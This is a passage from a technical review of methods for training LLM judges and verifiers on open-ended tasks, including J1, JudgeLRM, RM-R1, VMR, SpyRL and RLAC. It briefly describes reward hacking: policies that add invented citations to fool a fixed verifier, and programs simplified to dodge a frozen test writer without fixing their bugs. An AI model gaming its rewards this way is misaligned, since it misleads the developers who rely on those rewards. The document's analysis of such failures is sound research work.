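The 70-billion-parameter judge improved a lot where the labels came mainly from answer keys, software tests or deliberate errors. It gained only 0.4 points on human preferences, which is within sampling error for 10,200 pairs, even though more than three quarters of the training pairs came from ordinary chat prompts.

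J1-70B shows the same split when compared with DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a preference-based reward model trained on 237,000 pairs. J1-70B scores higher on questions with known answers (72.9 to 66.7) but lower on human preferences (66.3 to 68.3), so its overall lead on PPE comes entirely from the questions with known answers. The models differ in size and starting point as well as method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning rather than producing a single score.

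Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that J1 beats DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, on tasks without verifiable answers, but this claim looks too strong. Their evidence is from RewardBench, where J1 leads on difficult chat prompts (90.1 to 83.6) and safety (91.9 to 86.4). However, they also used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to report, and DeepSeek-R1 leads on PPE's human preferences (68.0 to 66.3).

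One plausible reason the human-preference score barely moved is that little improvement was possible. The labels are individual Chatbot Arena votes, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-BTRM-27B all score between 67 and 69, so the votes may be too inconsistent to predict much more accurately.

The other explanation is that the artificial pairs train the judge on the wrong distinction. An answer to a distorted instruction is worse because it doesn't do what the user asked, so a judge can earn its reward by detecting the mismatch, without learning which of two relevant answers is better organised, kinder or more persuasive. The large gain on FollowBenchEval fits this explanation. So does the 8-billion-parameter model's gain on human preferences, since a weak judge may still be missing obvious mismatches.

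Both are probably true, and the second matters more for training a policy. All the responses in a GRPO group answer the same instruction. A competent policy asked for a winter camping list will seldom produce a beach list, so the difference J1 learned to detect will often be missing from the responses it ranks.

### Four ways to reward a judge

Other projects published in 2025 use different labels and rewards.

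| Judge | Source of the labels | What the judge outputs | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Artificially worsened responses | The better response, or a score | Matching the known ranking |
| JudgeLRM | GPT-4's scores | Two scores from 1 to 10 | Format, ranking, closeness to GPT-4's scores, a wide enough gap |
| RM-R1 | Existing preference pairs | The better response | +1 for matching the label, −1 otherwise |
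| DeepSeek-GRM | Preference data and labelled responses | A score from 1 to 10 for each response | +1 if the best response alone scores highest, −1 otherwise |

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the most elaborate reward. Each of its 100,000 training examples contains two answers that GPT-4 scored. The judge gets 1 point for correct formatting and 2 for ranking the answers as GPT-4 did, or loses 1.5 if it fails to. It gets another 1 for matching both scores exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and its two scoring errors add up to no more than 2. It gets a further 0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

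If GPT-4 gave scores of 8 and 5, a judge that gives the same scores earns a reward of 4.2. A judge that gives 9 and 4 earns 3.8, and one that gives 7 and 6 earns 3.6. Both are off by one point on each score, but the reward is higher for overstating the gap between the scores than for understating it. A judge that reverses the scores to 5 and 8 earns −0.5.

Removing the rewards for closeness and gap lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human labels on PandaLM, a separate test set, from 78.3% to 75.8%. With ties left out, agreement fell by only about 1 point, so these rewards seem to help mainly with recognising answers of equal quality. A bonus for longer reasoning didn't raise agreement.

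JudgeLRM has no consistency reward, but its verdicts stayed the same 84.5% of the time when the two responses swapped positions, up from 77.1% for the model it started from. The share of pairs on which it favoured the first position fell from 13.0% to 5.4%, while the share on which it favoured the second stayed at about 10%. Its net bias is therefore towards the second position, and is larger than the starting model's net bias towards the first.

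*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest reward and concentrates on preparing the judge before reinforcement learning starts. Stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first receive about 9,000 pairs of responses with the correct verdicts and write reasons for those verdicts. The judge learns to imitate this reasoning, and GRPO then trains it on a larger set of preference pairs. Following its prompt, the judge classifies each task. If the task has a checkable answer, the judge solves it before comparing the responses. If it is a chat task, the judge writes its own weighted rubric.

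A 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8 on RewardBench before verifier training. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5, and the full recipe raised it to 91.4. But on ordinary chat prompts, reinforcement learning alone lowered the score from 95.8 to 92.5, and the full recipe only brought it back to 95.3. The score on difficult chat prompts rose from 74.3 to 83.1. Training without the imitation stage also became unstable near the end, and the reward dropped sharply.

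In one published example, someone asked about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained by reinforcement learning alone chose a tidy list that included some symptoms that aren't typical of the disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight in its rubric and chose the other answer. One selected example is weak evidence, but it shows how the choice of criteria can determine which answer a judge prefers.

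*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, which can score any number of responses together. It writes principles for the prompt, criticises each response against them, and then assigns the scores. It earns +1 if the best response gets a higher score than every other, and −1 otherwise. If B is the best of responses A, B and C, scores of 6, 8 and 7 earn +1, while 6, 8 and 8 earn −1 because B ties with C. The order of the other two doesn't affect the reward, so the judge isn't rewarded for telling a mediocre response from a terrible one. When there is only one response, its score must match the label exactly to earn +1.

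Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM is also trained to imitate sampled judgements, using only those that reached the right verdict. For some difficult pairs, Liu and colleagues gave the model the correct verdict in advance and found that it sometimes took shortcuts in its critique. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score on four benchmarks from 68.8 to 69.9. Summing the scores from 32 judgements raised the average to 71.0, and using a second model to filter out the weaker half of them raised it to 72.8. With this filtering, the extra computation at judging time added 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 from reinforcement learning.

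DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, the reward model that outscored J1 on PPE's human preferences, comes from the same study. It beat DeepSeek-GRM on both halves of PPE but scored 57.9 to DeepSeek-GRM's 69.0 on RMB, another benchmark of preference pairs, so its advantage over J1 may not extend to other preference datasets.

### Does the reasoning help?

Developers could train a model to output the verdict directly, without reasoning first. In *RM-R1*, this gave an average of 77.4 over three benchmarks, compared with 81.2 for the full recipe on the same data. Imitating the stronger models' reasoning on only about 9,000 examples gave 79.2. Writing out reasons before the verdict seems to help, but a good part of the benefit comes from copying a stronger model's reasons.

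*JudgeLRM* provides some evidence that reasoning helps most in areas where more judgements need it. Chen, Hu and colleagues divided the PandaLM questions into five areas and rated how many of the judgements in each needed reasoning. In office tasks, where only 7% did, JudgeLRM was no better than a model fine-tuned to copy GPT-4's judgements. In entertainment and media, where 29% did, its F1 score was 4.5 points higher. The gains in the other three areas fell between these two and rose with the share of judgements that needed reasoning, but five areas are too few to establish a trend. The questions were grouped by subject rather than by whether the task was open-ended, so the results don't show whether reasoning helps with questions of taste.

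### Learning from the annotator's reasons

A reward for the final verdict gives a judge very little information about an open-ended task. Suppose the judge decides that originality matters most in a story, applies that standard carefully, and picks the response that the annotator rejected. GRPO makes the whole judgement less probable, including the careful application of the standard. The annotator may have explained that the story had to stick to real events, which identifies the mistake, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use that explanation.

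Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, use the annotators' written reasons, usually one or two sentences per pair. One model plays two roles. As the student, it judges the pair normally. As the teacher, it reads the same judgement with the annotator's reasons added and predicts each next token. Training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's at every token:

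loss = average over tokens of KL(student's prediction ‖ teacher's prediction)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The judge doesn't receive the reasons when it is in use. Like reinforcement learning, this self-distillation trains the model on judgements it has just produced, but it uses a token-by-token comparison instead of a reward.

The comparison concentrates the feedback on the passages where the judge chooses its criteria. In a sample of 102 judgements, the passages that name and define criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the total divergence. In one case, the student put an 83% probability on originality as its next criterion for a story. The annotator had stressed factually verifiable details, and the teacher shifted probability towards words such as "correctness" and "fidelity".

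Hong and colleagues then measure how much the annotator's reasons reduce the model's uncertainty at each token, and exclude from training the 70% of tokens where the reduction is largest. They argue that these tokens teach the judge to memorise particular words, while the rest keep several suitable criteria available. Discarding the tokens with the smallest reductions, or random tokens, gave worse results, which supports their rule but doesn't establish why it works.

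A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on the same preference data in three ways. The comparison method rewards only the verdict, using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Test | Verdict reward only | Self-distillation | With tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1 | 76.7 | 80.5 |
| Staying on topic (RewardBench 2) | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
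| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4 | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |

Basic self-distillation made the judge better at chat, factuality and staying on topic but worse at mathematics, code and safety, so its average didn't improve. Dropping tokens recovered some of those losses, but the overall gain depended on how many were dropped. The average was 80.6 with 30% of tokens dropped, 80.7 with 50% and 82.5 with 70%. These comparisons used the same two benchmarks as the main results, so the headline figure may be somewhat inflated.

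Factual claims are true or false, although Hong and colleagues class factuality as subjective because the judge has to put accuracy above persuasive presentation. The chat results are therefore closer to a test of open-ended judgement, and a creative-writing experiment is closer still. Another model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and each judge chose a winner through rounds of pairwise comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with reference responses. Responses chosen by the judge trained only on verdicts won 55.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for those chosen by the best self-distilled judge. The result depends on Claude Sonnet 5's preferences, and nobody trained a policy on the judges' choices. Even so, it is the most direct sign in any of these projects that a training method improved judgement of creative writing.

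In these tests, the best self-distilled judge scored 87.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 82.7 for J1-70B in its own report. On the average of both benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 scored 76.9, only slightly above the 76.1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on verdicts alone. The Qwen3 model also had different training data, but a better starting model evidently helps as much as an elaborate training method. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from 2025 with no special training as a judge, averaged 84.5, higher than all the trained judges in the comparison.

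### Better scores without training

If a general model can already judge this well, part of the remaining problem may be how developers read its verdicts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) get more accurate judgements from existing models without training them. They prompt an ordinary model and use the probabilities behind its answer.

An ordinary judge outputs its most probable score. Suppose it puts 60% on a score of 5 and 40% on 4 for one response, and 90% on 5 and 10% on 4 for another. Both get a 5. Averaging over the probabilities gives 4.6 and 4.9, so the second response wins. The full method also averages over repeated judgements and separate criteria:

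R = (1 / CK) × Σ p(v) φ(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of score token v, φ(v) is its numerical value, and the sum runs over all score levels, K repetitions and C criteria.

Kwok and colleagues measured the effect on Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks with checkable outcomes, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. Scoring on 20 levels instead of the coarsest scale raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Using 16 repetitions instead of one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%, but the benefit levels off because repetition can't remove consistent biases. Judging by a single criterion gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, while averaging three gave 78.3%. The three criteria were whether the work met the specification, whether the output had the right form, and whether the logs showed errors.

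Much of the gain comes from breaking ties. In one task, two attempts to speed up a database query looked similar, but only one included a check that the new query returned the same results. Out of 100 judgements on a five-point scale, 88 were ties and 12 favoured the correct attempt. Averaging on a 20-point scale removed the ties and got 77 judgements right, but it got the other 23 wrong. The ordinary judge had never favoured the wrong attempt. Settling the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have given about 56 correct judgements, so the hidden probabilities contained useful information.

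The method also reduces the number of pairwise comparisons. Kwok and colleagues arrange the candidates in a ring in random order and compare neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in each position and position bias tends to cancel out. They then compare every candidate only with the few leaders. For 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 190.

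They tested the framework on coding, robotics and medical-records tasks, all of which have a definite goal. They also used its scores as the reward in GRPO training on mathematics, where Qwen3-8B needed about 10% less data to reach the same performance. They again trained only the policy. None of these tests involves choosing between two good essays. In that case, finer scores could do harm by replacing ties with tiny differences, which GRPO would amplify even if they were noise.

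## Can an open-ended task be turned into one with a checkable answer?

J1 learns to judge from pairs of responses with a known ranking. Developers can also give such pairs to the policy itself as multiple-choice questions. The policy reads a prompt and two finished responses and picks the better one, and a rule checks its pick against the known ranking. The reward is exact and takes almost no compute, but it measures only the policy's choice, not its writing. Developers can instead have the policy write as a player in a game. They know which player holds which information, so they can check the players' guesses about it.

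### Preference pairs as multiple-choice questions

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Baidu, introduced the multiple-choice method in *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks* (2025) and named it Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation (VMR). VMR needs only two responses and someone's preference between them, whereas VeriFree and RLPR need a reference answer for the policy to reproduce.

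Each question starts with a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ from an existing preference dataset. A program puts the two responses in random order and labels them A and B. The policy reasons about them and writes a letter in a box, and software made for checking mathematical answers reads the letter. The reward is

R = 1 if the policy chooses y⁺, and 0 if it chooses y⁻

Training on these questions alone made the policy's responses collapse in length. This is understandable, since a multiple-choice answer is one letter, perhaps with a sentence of explanation, and nothing in the reward encourages the policy to write more. The revised version of VMR therefore adds a second term:

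J = E[R] + 0.1 × E[S]

Here E is the expected value and S is a score from a preference-based reward model. For this term, the policy generates ordinary responses to a 5% subsample of the prompts.

### Two versions of the results

The revised experiments use about 20,000 questions and give each training method the same number of samples and the same compute. The table shows average benchmark scores for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in both versions.

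| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks averaged | 8 | 7 |
| Untrained model | 32.70 | 32.66 |
| Direct preference optimisation | not tested | 33.77 |
| Reward-model training | 36.28 | 37.47 |
| VMR | 38.69 | 40.76 |
| VMR's gain over the untrained model | 5.99 | 8.10 |
| VMR's lead over reward-model training | 2.41 | 3.29 |

The average gain of 5.99 points "over the baseline" in the first version's abstract is measured against the untrained model. The lead over reward-model training, which is the comparison that matters to a developer, was 2.41 points. The revised figures are higher on both comparisons, but they come from different benchmarks and a different mix of rewards. In the first version, half of the training examples were ordinary prompts scored by a reward model, so the model reward was a large part of the training rather than a small correction.

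The prompts account for some of VMR's lead. In the revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 1.75 points on identical prompts. In the first version, adding the prompts from the preference pairs lowered the reward-model baseline's score from 36.28 to 34.86, so extra prompts alone didn't produce VMR's gain.

The average also depends heavily on one benchmark. In the first version, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses to general requests, rose from 15.54 to 39.41. This increase accounts for half of the 5.99-point average gain. Without AlpacaEval 2.0, VMR's lead over reward-model training falls from 2.41 points to 1.23. MTBench can barely affect the average because it scores responses out of 10.

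LLM judges score five of the eight benchmarks in the first version, including both creative-writing tests. On those five, VMR led reward-model training by an average of 3.1 points. On the other three, where programs check whether responses follow explicit instructions, it led by 1.2. The larger lead could mean that VMR mostly improves qualities that no program can check, or that it trains the policy to produce responses that LLM judges score highly. Length doesn't explain the larger lead, because on the four benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues counted words, VMR's responses were about as long as those of the model trained only with a reward model.

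### What does the rule verify?

The rule checks whether the policy's choice matches a label. For some pairs, this is close to checking a fact. For example, the published template has two responses about the attacks of September 11, 2001, one of which opens with the claim that they were an inside job. If that response endorsed the claim and the other rejected it, evidence could support labeling the other as better.

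The other published example has two sets of instructions for making herb tea. One says to boil the water in a saucepan and strain out the herbs, while the other uses a teapot and suggests adding honey. Which is better is a matter of taste, but the dataset records a choice somebody made before training began. The rule treats that choice as the correct answer and only checks for a match, so picking the other recipe scores 0.

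A language model, rather than a person, may have chosen the preferred response in some of VMR's pairs. The pairs come from three preference datasets, and one of them, Magpie, contains data that researchers synthesised by prompting language models. If a model chose the preferred response, VMR rewards agreement with an LLM judge, just as training against that judge would.

If an editor agrees with 75% of the labels, a policy that always chooses what the editor prefers would earn an average reward of 0.75. A policy that has learned the annotators' habits could earn more, so training pulls the policy away from the editor's taste wherever the editor disagrees with the labels. The first version also removed pairs that the model already got right more than 85% of the time. This saves computation on easy pairs, but it probably raises the share of pairs with doubtful labels, because a model may fail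 on a pair when its label is wrong or arbitrary.

A policy can also satisfy the rule by luck more easily than in mathematics, where a random number is almost never the right answer. If a policy recognises the labelled response in 40% of pairs and guesses in the rest, it will be right 70% of the time, and 43% of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. GRPO reinforces the reasoning behind those guesses too. Over many samples the lucky and unlucky guesses should cancel out, but until then they add noise.

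The herb tea example shows how weakly the reward depends on the reasoning. The policy, trained only on multiple-choice questions, writes that answer A is "more straightforward and focused", but then puts B in the box. If B was the preferred response, this output earned the full reward, and training made every token of its argument for A more likely. The prompt may have contributed to the mistake, since it first specifies 1 or 2 as the answer format and later A or B.

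Moving the judgement into a dataset has advantages. Anyone with the labels and the policy's outputs can recompute every reward and get the same numbers, which isn't true of a judge that samples its verdicts or that a company may update. People can also inspect and correct the labels. The policy can't raise its reward through flattery or padding, because it didn't write either of the responses and its explanation doesn't affect the reward.

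It can still pick up biases from the labels, such as a preference for length. The policy may then write longer responses itself, even though the rule never rewarded it for doing so.

### Why would choosing improve writing?

VMR trains the policy almost entirely on reading other models' responses, but the benchmarks mostly test what it writes. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that can tell good responses from bad ones can use that ability to write better ones. This ability most plausibly carries over through reasoning, because a reasoning model plans before it writes. If it has practised weighing clarity against completeness in other models' responses, it may do the same when planning its own.

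Some of the evidence fits this explanation. A non-reasoning model gained only 0.50 points, as expected if the benefit came through planning. In the first version, the model trained with VMR used about a third fewer words to reason than the model trained with a reward model, yet scored higher. Direct preference optimisation, which also learns from preferred and rejected responses, gained only 1.11 points over the untrained model, so preference labels don't produce the improvement under every training method.

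The published comparison of the two models' reasoning is less convincing. In it, a user asks for a poem about missing classes that ends with the question "Can I get my money back for the classes I missed?" The reward-trained model's plan includes a section about finances, and the VMR model's plan includes one about regret and loss. Zhang and colleagues mark the first plan as a failure to understand what the user really wants. But the user might well want the poem to mention money, since it has to end with a question about a refund.

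The biggest gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show how much the reward-model term contributes. The term has a small weight and applies to few prompts, but it is the only part of the revised objective that grades full responses written by the policy. Zhang and colleagues report response lengths for multiple-choice training alone, but no benchmark scores. Their comparison of VMR with full reward-model training doesn't isolate the small term's effect. To do that, they would need to train one model with only the multiple-choice reward and another with only the small reward-model term, then compare both with the combination. If the small term alone recovered most of the gain, the multiple-choice reward would matter much less than the method's name suggests.

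### A game with a known spy

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, create a checkable answer while still having the policy write. In their general method, reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR), the training program chooses a fact and hides it, and the model has to work it out from a set of responses. The program can check the model's answer against the fact it chose, so no annotator has to supply a label.

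SpyRL, their implementation, is based on a party game called Who Is the Spy? Suppose the task is to summarise a government report. Five copies of the same model play. Four of them, the civilians, read the whole report, while the fifth, the spy, reads a version with a continuous 20% of the text masked. Each player writes a summary, and then all five read the summaries and vote for the one they think the spy wrote. A correct vote earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a GRPO-style calculation turns these rewards into advantages.

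The writers' rewards depend on how many votes they receive. If the spy receives m_s votes, civilian j receives m_j, and the four civilians receive m̄ on average, then

spy's reward = −β(m_s − m̄)

civilian j's reward = (β/4)(m_s − m̄) − λ(m_j − m̄)

The constant β sets the strength of the competition between the spy and the civilians, and λ sets the strength of the competition among the civilians. If both are 1, and the spy gets three votes and one civilian gets two, then m̄ is 0.5. The spy's reward is −2.5, the suspected civilian's is −0.875, and the other three civilians get 1.125 each. The rewards always add up to zero.

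The spy usually does worse because it has less information. SpyRL corrects for this by subtracting a running average of each role's rewards. If spies have been averaging −3, a reward of −2.5 counts as a good result, and training makes that summary more likely. Training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with this correction raised its average score on seven mathematical and general reasoning benchmarks from 41.4 to 50.4. When the correction was left out, the score fell to 37.5.

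Training alternates between voting and writing. The voters train until they are at least 90% accurate and rarely abstain, and then the writers train against them. When the voters' error rate reaches 40% or they abstain on half their votes, training switches back to the voters. Updating both at once lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Math500, a mathematics test, from 68.2% to 53.1%, because inaccurate votes gave the writers misleading rewards.

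### How much did the game improve writing?

For creative writing, the civilians see a story prompt and the spy sees a damaged version of it. Ten PhD students ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They placed SpyRL's version of Qwen3-4B above the untrained model on 80% of prompts from WritingPrompts and 85% from WritingBench. This is stronger evidence than a win rate from an LLM judge, but each prompt apparently had only one rater (ten people with 40 prompts each), so we can't tell how often the students would have agreed.

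On summaries of government reports, the same model's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, rose from 30.2 to 36.7. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to the untrained model's in an average of 74% of comparisons across five datasets. SpyRL also beat R-Zero and Absolute Zero, two methods in which a model generates its own problems and solves them. Beating R-Zero is weak evidence that SpyRL works well, because both methods were designed for problems with checkable answers and R-Zero barely improved summaries or stories.

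In a harder test, SpyRL was compared with a policy that GPT-4o had graded against rubrics during training. GPT-4o also judged the comparison and preferred SpyRL's stories 48–49% of the time, close to a tie. This result may understate SpyRL's quality, because GPT-4o's own grades were used to train the other policy. Wang and colleagues put the extra cost of that grading at about $900, which SpyRL avoids.

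Wang and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's verdicts against the students' rankings. When GPT-4o chose SpyRL as the overall winner, the students agreed 91% of the time. But a judge that always picked SpyRL would have agreed with them almost 80% of the time.

### When do votes track quality?

Only the voters' rewards are verifiable, because votes can be checked against the spy's known identity. There is no known answer for which story is best, and the writers' rewards depend entirely on the voters' judgements. A comment in the published algorithm labels the writers' rewards "non-verifiable". SpyRL trains its own judge, without quality labels, instead of using an outside one.

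The reward can distinguish between civilians, who are all fully informed, only if some voters wrongly accuse one of them. If every vote goes to the spy, all four civilians get the same reward, and once the running averages catch up, no writer gets a useful signal. When the voters are 90% accurate and nobody abstains, an average of half a vote per game goes to a civilian, but nothing checks whether these votes go to the civilian who wrote the worst story.

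There is good reason to think that a voter's suspicion often tracks quality, at least for summaries. A voter trained to notice missing information will suspect a summary that leaves out an important finding, and the omission is a fault whether the writer never saw the finding or just ignored it. The link is weaker for stories, because the voter would take a brilliant story that ignores the prompt for a spy's work, but not a dull one that follows the prompt closely.

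Wang and colleagues partly make up for this in the instructions. They tell voters to look for shallow meaning, weak narrative craft and low creativity, as well as departures from the prompt. This is in effect a short rubric, and it adds their own view of good writing to a reward that is supposed to come from the game. With practice, voters should rely less on any of these criteria that don't help identify the spy. Voters are also told that civilians tend to converge on the same theme, which could lead them to penalise an unusual reading of the prompt. But the students rated SpyRL's stories as more novel than the untrained model's at least 80% of the time, so the game doesn't seem to have made the stories conventional. The writers are told to use fresh imagery and make non-obvious choices, which may have helped.

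Wang and colleagues tested whether votes track output quality by running 100 games for each task and having GPT-4o rank the five outputs. Players who received more votes had worse average ranks. However, the analysis pools spies with civilians. Spies attract votes and write from incomplete information, so they could produce this pattern on their own. A more useful test would check whether votes still predict quality among the civilians, who all saw the same material.

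The hidden information also has to affect the quality of the spy's writing without giving the spy away in other ways. If the masked passage is irrelevant, the spy writes as well as everyone else and the voters can only guess. If the voters can spot the spy by something trivial, such as length or a formatting error, they can win without judging quality. The amount masked seems less important, since masking 40% of a report worked about as well as masking 20%. For stories, the paper is inconsistent about the amount. In the main text, 20% of the prompt is masked, but according to the published instructions to players, the spy saw no prompt at all.

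The players also need to practise something close to the task developers care about. Training on the summarisation game improved creative writing, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model 59% of the time. A mathematical version of the game made creative writing worse, with a win rate of 41%. The gap between training and testing is larger for VMR, because its policy mostly practises choosing but is tested on writing.

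### Has the need for ground truth gone away?

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to turn reference responses into components, with a training set of 100,000 open-ended instructions and responses. A program can then check a new response against these components without another model reading it. But GPT-4o-mini has to decide which parts of the reference matter, and a good response that takes a different approach may contain few of them. The experiments include a control with random rewards, which can show whether any improvement comes from the reward or just from the training procedure. SpyRL has no such control for its writing results.

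*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) has a model write a scoring program that combines several marks between 0 and 1 through an explicit formula, with weights, minimum standards or penalties. For example, the program might take the lower of a response's marks for accuracy and clarity, so that clear writing can't make up for false claims. Anyone can recompute the score from the marks, but each mark is still a judgement, such as whether the response is clear.

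In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use no outside labels. One model writes several responses to a prompt and compares them in pairs. The share of comparisons that each response wins determines its place in an overall ranking, and a verdict earns +1 if it agrees with this ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. A program can check this agreement exactly, but the check only measures consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time can still earn the full reward.

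| Method | What a program can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| VMR | The choice matches the label | The preference labels |
| SpyRL, voting | The vote names the spy | Nothing about the spy's identity |
| SpyRL, writing | The number of votes received | That suspicion tracks poor writing |
| Reference components | The response against a list of components | The reference and the choice of components |
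| Scoring program | The calculation of the total | The individual marks |
| SERL, judging | The verdict fits the judge's own ranking | The judge's preferences |

Most of these methods still need ground truth, but in a different place. VMR needs it in the labels, the reference method in a model answer, and the scoring program in the separate marks. SpyRL's voting stage comes closest to removing the need, since nobody can reasonably dispute who the spy is. But the spy's identity depends only on who saw which document, so the votes have to be tested against readers' judgements to find out whether they also measure good writing. Wang and colleagues compared them only with GPT-4o's rankings.

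Turning an open-ended task into a checkable one can still be worthwhile. Developers who doubt a VMR reward can give the same pairs to new annotators and count how many labels they would reverse. For SpyRL's reward, they have to test the voters again after each round of training, because the judge has changed.

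## Can the verifier and the model it grades be trained together?

Most verifiers stay fixed while the policy changes, which can make their judgements less reliable. Developers can instead train the two together, so that the verifier keeps learning from the policy's current responses. SpyRL, for example, retrains its voters whenever the writers start to fool them. Joint training works best when something outside both models can determine whether the verifier was right.

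### Why a fixed verifier falls behind

A verifier's error rates depend on the responses it grades. For example, if answers that cite a source are usually more accurate in the verifier's training data, it learns to reward citations. This works at first, but the policy then learns to add citations, some of them invented, to every answer, until citations no longer separate good answers from bad. The verifier's J, the share of the signal that remains after its errors, has then fallen even though the verifier hasn't changed.

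In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a decline of this kind in programming. They froze a model that writes tests meant to expose bugs in the policy's programs. Over three rounds of training, the share of its tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. When they trained the test writer alongside the policy, the share stayed above 39%. The policy trained this way also ended up slightly better, so the difference can't be explained by the frozen test writer having fewer bugs to find. The frozen model had started to repeat minor variations of its earlier tests, and the policy could avoid them by simplifying its programs without fixing the bugs.

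### A critic that looks for the weakest point

In its 2024 work on prover-verifier games, OpenAI trained a writer and a checker together. One model wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, some deliberately wrong but convincing, and a smaller model learned to recognise the correct ones. Stored answers determined which solutions were correct. Wu and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (RLAC), needs only a way to check one narrow point at a time, not a stored answer for the whole response.

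The policy, or generator, writes a response. A second language model, the critic, identifies a point where the response is likely to be wrong. An external validator, such as a program that looks up facts in Wikipedia, checks only that point. If the response is wrong there, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If the response is right, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

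The method relies on a simple identity. Let R(c) be 1 if the response is right on point c and 0 if it is wrong. Then

response fully correct = minimum of R(c) over all points c

One incorrect point makes the minimum 0, so if a critic always found that point, there would be no need to check the others.

In one published example, the generator writes an eight-sentence biography of Amina Wadud, a scholar of Islam. The sixth sentence calls her the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, but the prayer took place in a church hall in New York. Before training, the critic challenged the opening sentence, which describes her as a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. If the validator finds that claim true, the generator gets 1 despite the mistake in the sixth sentence. After training, the critic challenged the sixth sentence because of the prayer's location.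 If the validator confirms the mistake, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0.

Before looking up a claim, the validator checks that it appears in the sentence the critic named. Otherwise the critic could earn rewards by attributing false claims to the generator. Direct preference optimisation then trains the generator to favour responses that survived the critic's challenges, and the critic to favour challenges that exposed an error.

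RLAC is equivalent to checking everything only if the critic always finds a mistake when there is one. If it finds a mistake in 60% of flawed biographies, the other 40% still get the full reward. With a perfect validator, this gives a J of 0.6. Weakness in the critic early in training therefore matters. The generator's accuracy did dip at the start, from 65.3% to 64.1%, before it improved.

### How much checking does the critic save?

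Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, and with ArmoRM, a general reward model that doesn't check facts. The table shows the average number of facts in an eight-sentence biography.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Facts checked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
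| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC needed less than a fifth as many checks as FactTune-FS because its critic challenges only four of the roughly 30 facts in each biography. With ten biographies per person, a round of training takes 4,800 checks instead of about 36,000. Four-sentence biographies contain only about 17 facts, so the difference was smaller, and FactTune-FS made 4.4 times as many checks as RLAC. On articles about medical conditions, it made 6.8 times as many, and RLAC was again slightly more accurate (95.5% to 94.5%). These counts exclude the computation needed to run and train the critic.

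RLAC's lead in accuracy also held in three repeated runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, where it averaged 83.1%, compared with 79.3% for FactTune-FS. However, the same fact-checking tool, FactScore, supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. If the policy had learned to exploit the tool's mistakes, the test wouldn't show it.

Training the critic did not raise the share of correct facts. Qwen3-4B scored 82.5% with a frozen critic and 81.7% with full RLAC, which trains the critic too. But with the frozen critic, the model reached its score by writing less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 under full RLAC and 19.6 before training. The frozen critic had also stopped being useful by the end of training. About 81% of the facts it challenged were true, almost the same as the share of true facts in the test biographies overall (about 82%). If the training biographies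 were similar, the critic was doing little better than picking facts at random. Only about 60% of the facts the trained critic challenged were true.

In programming, the critic proposes an input on which the program should fail. One task was to resize a drawing canvas and fill the new area with empty pixels, but the generator's program also erased the existing drawing. The untrained critic proposed an empty canvas, which the program would handle correctly. The trained critic proposed an already filled canvas, which exposes the bug.

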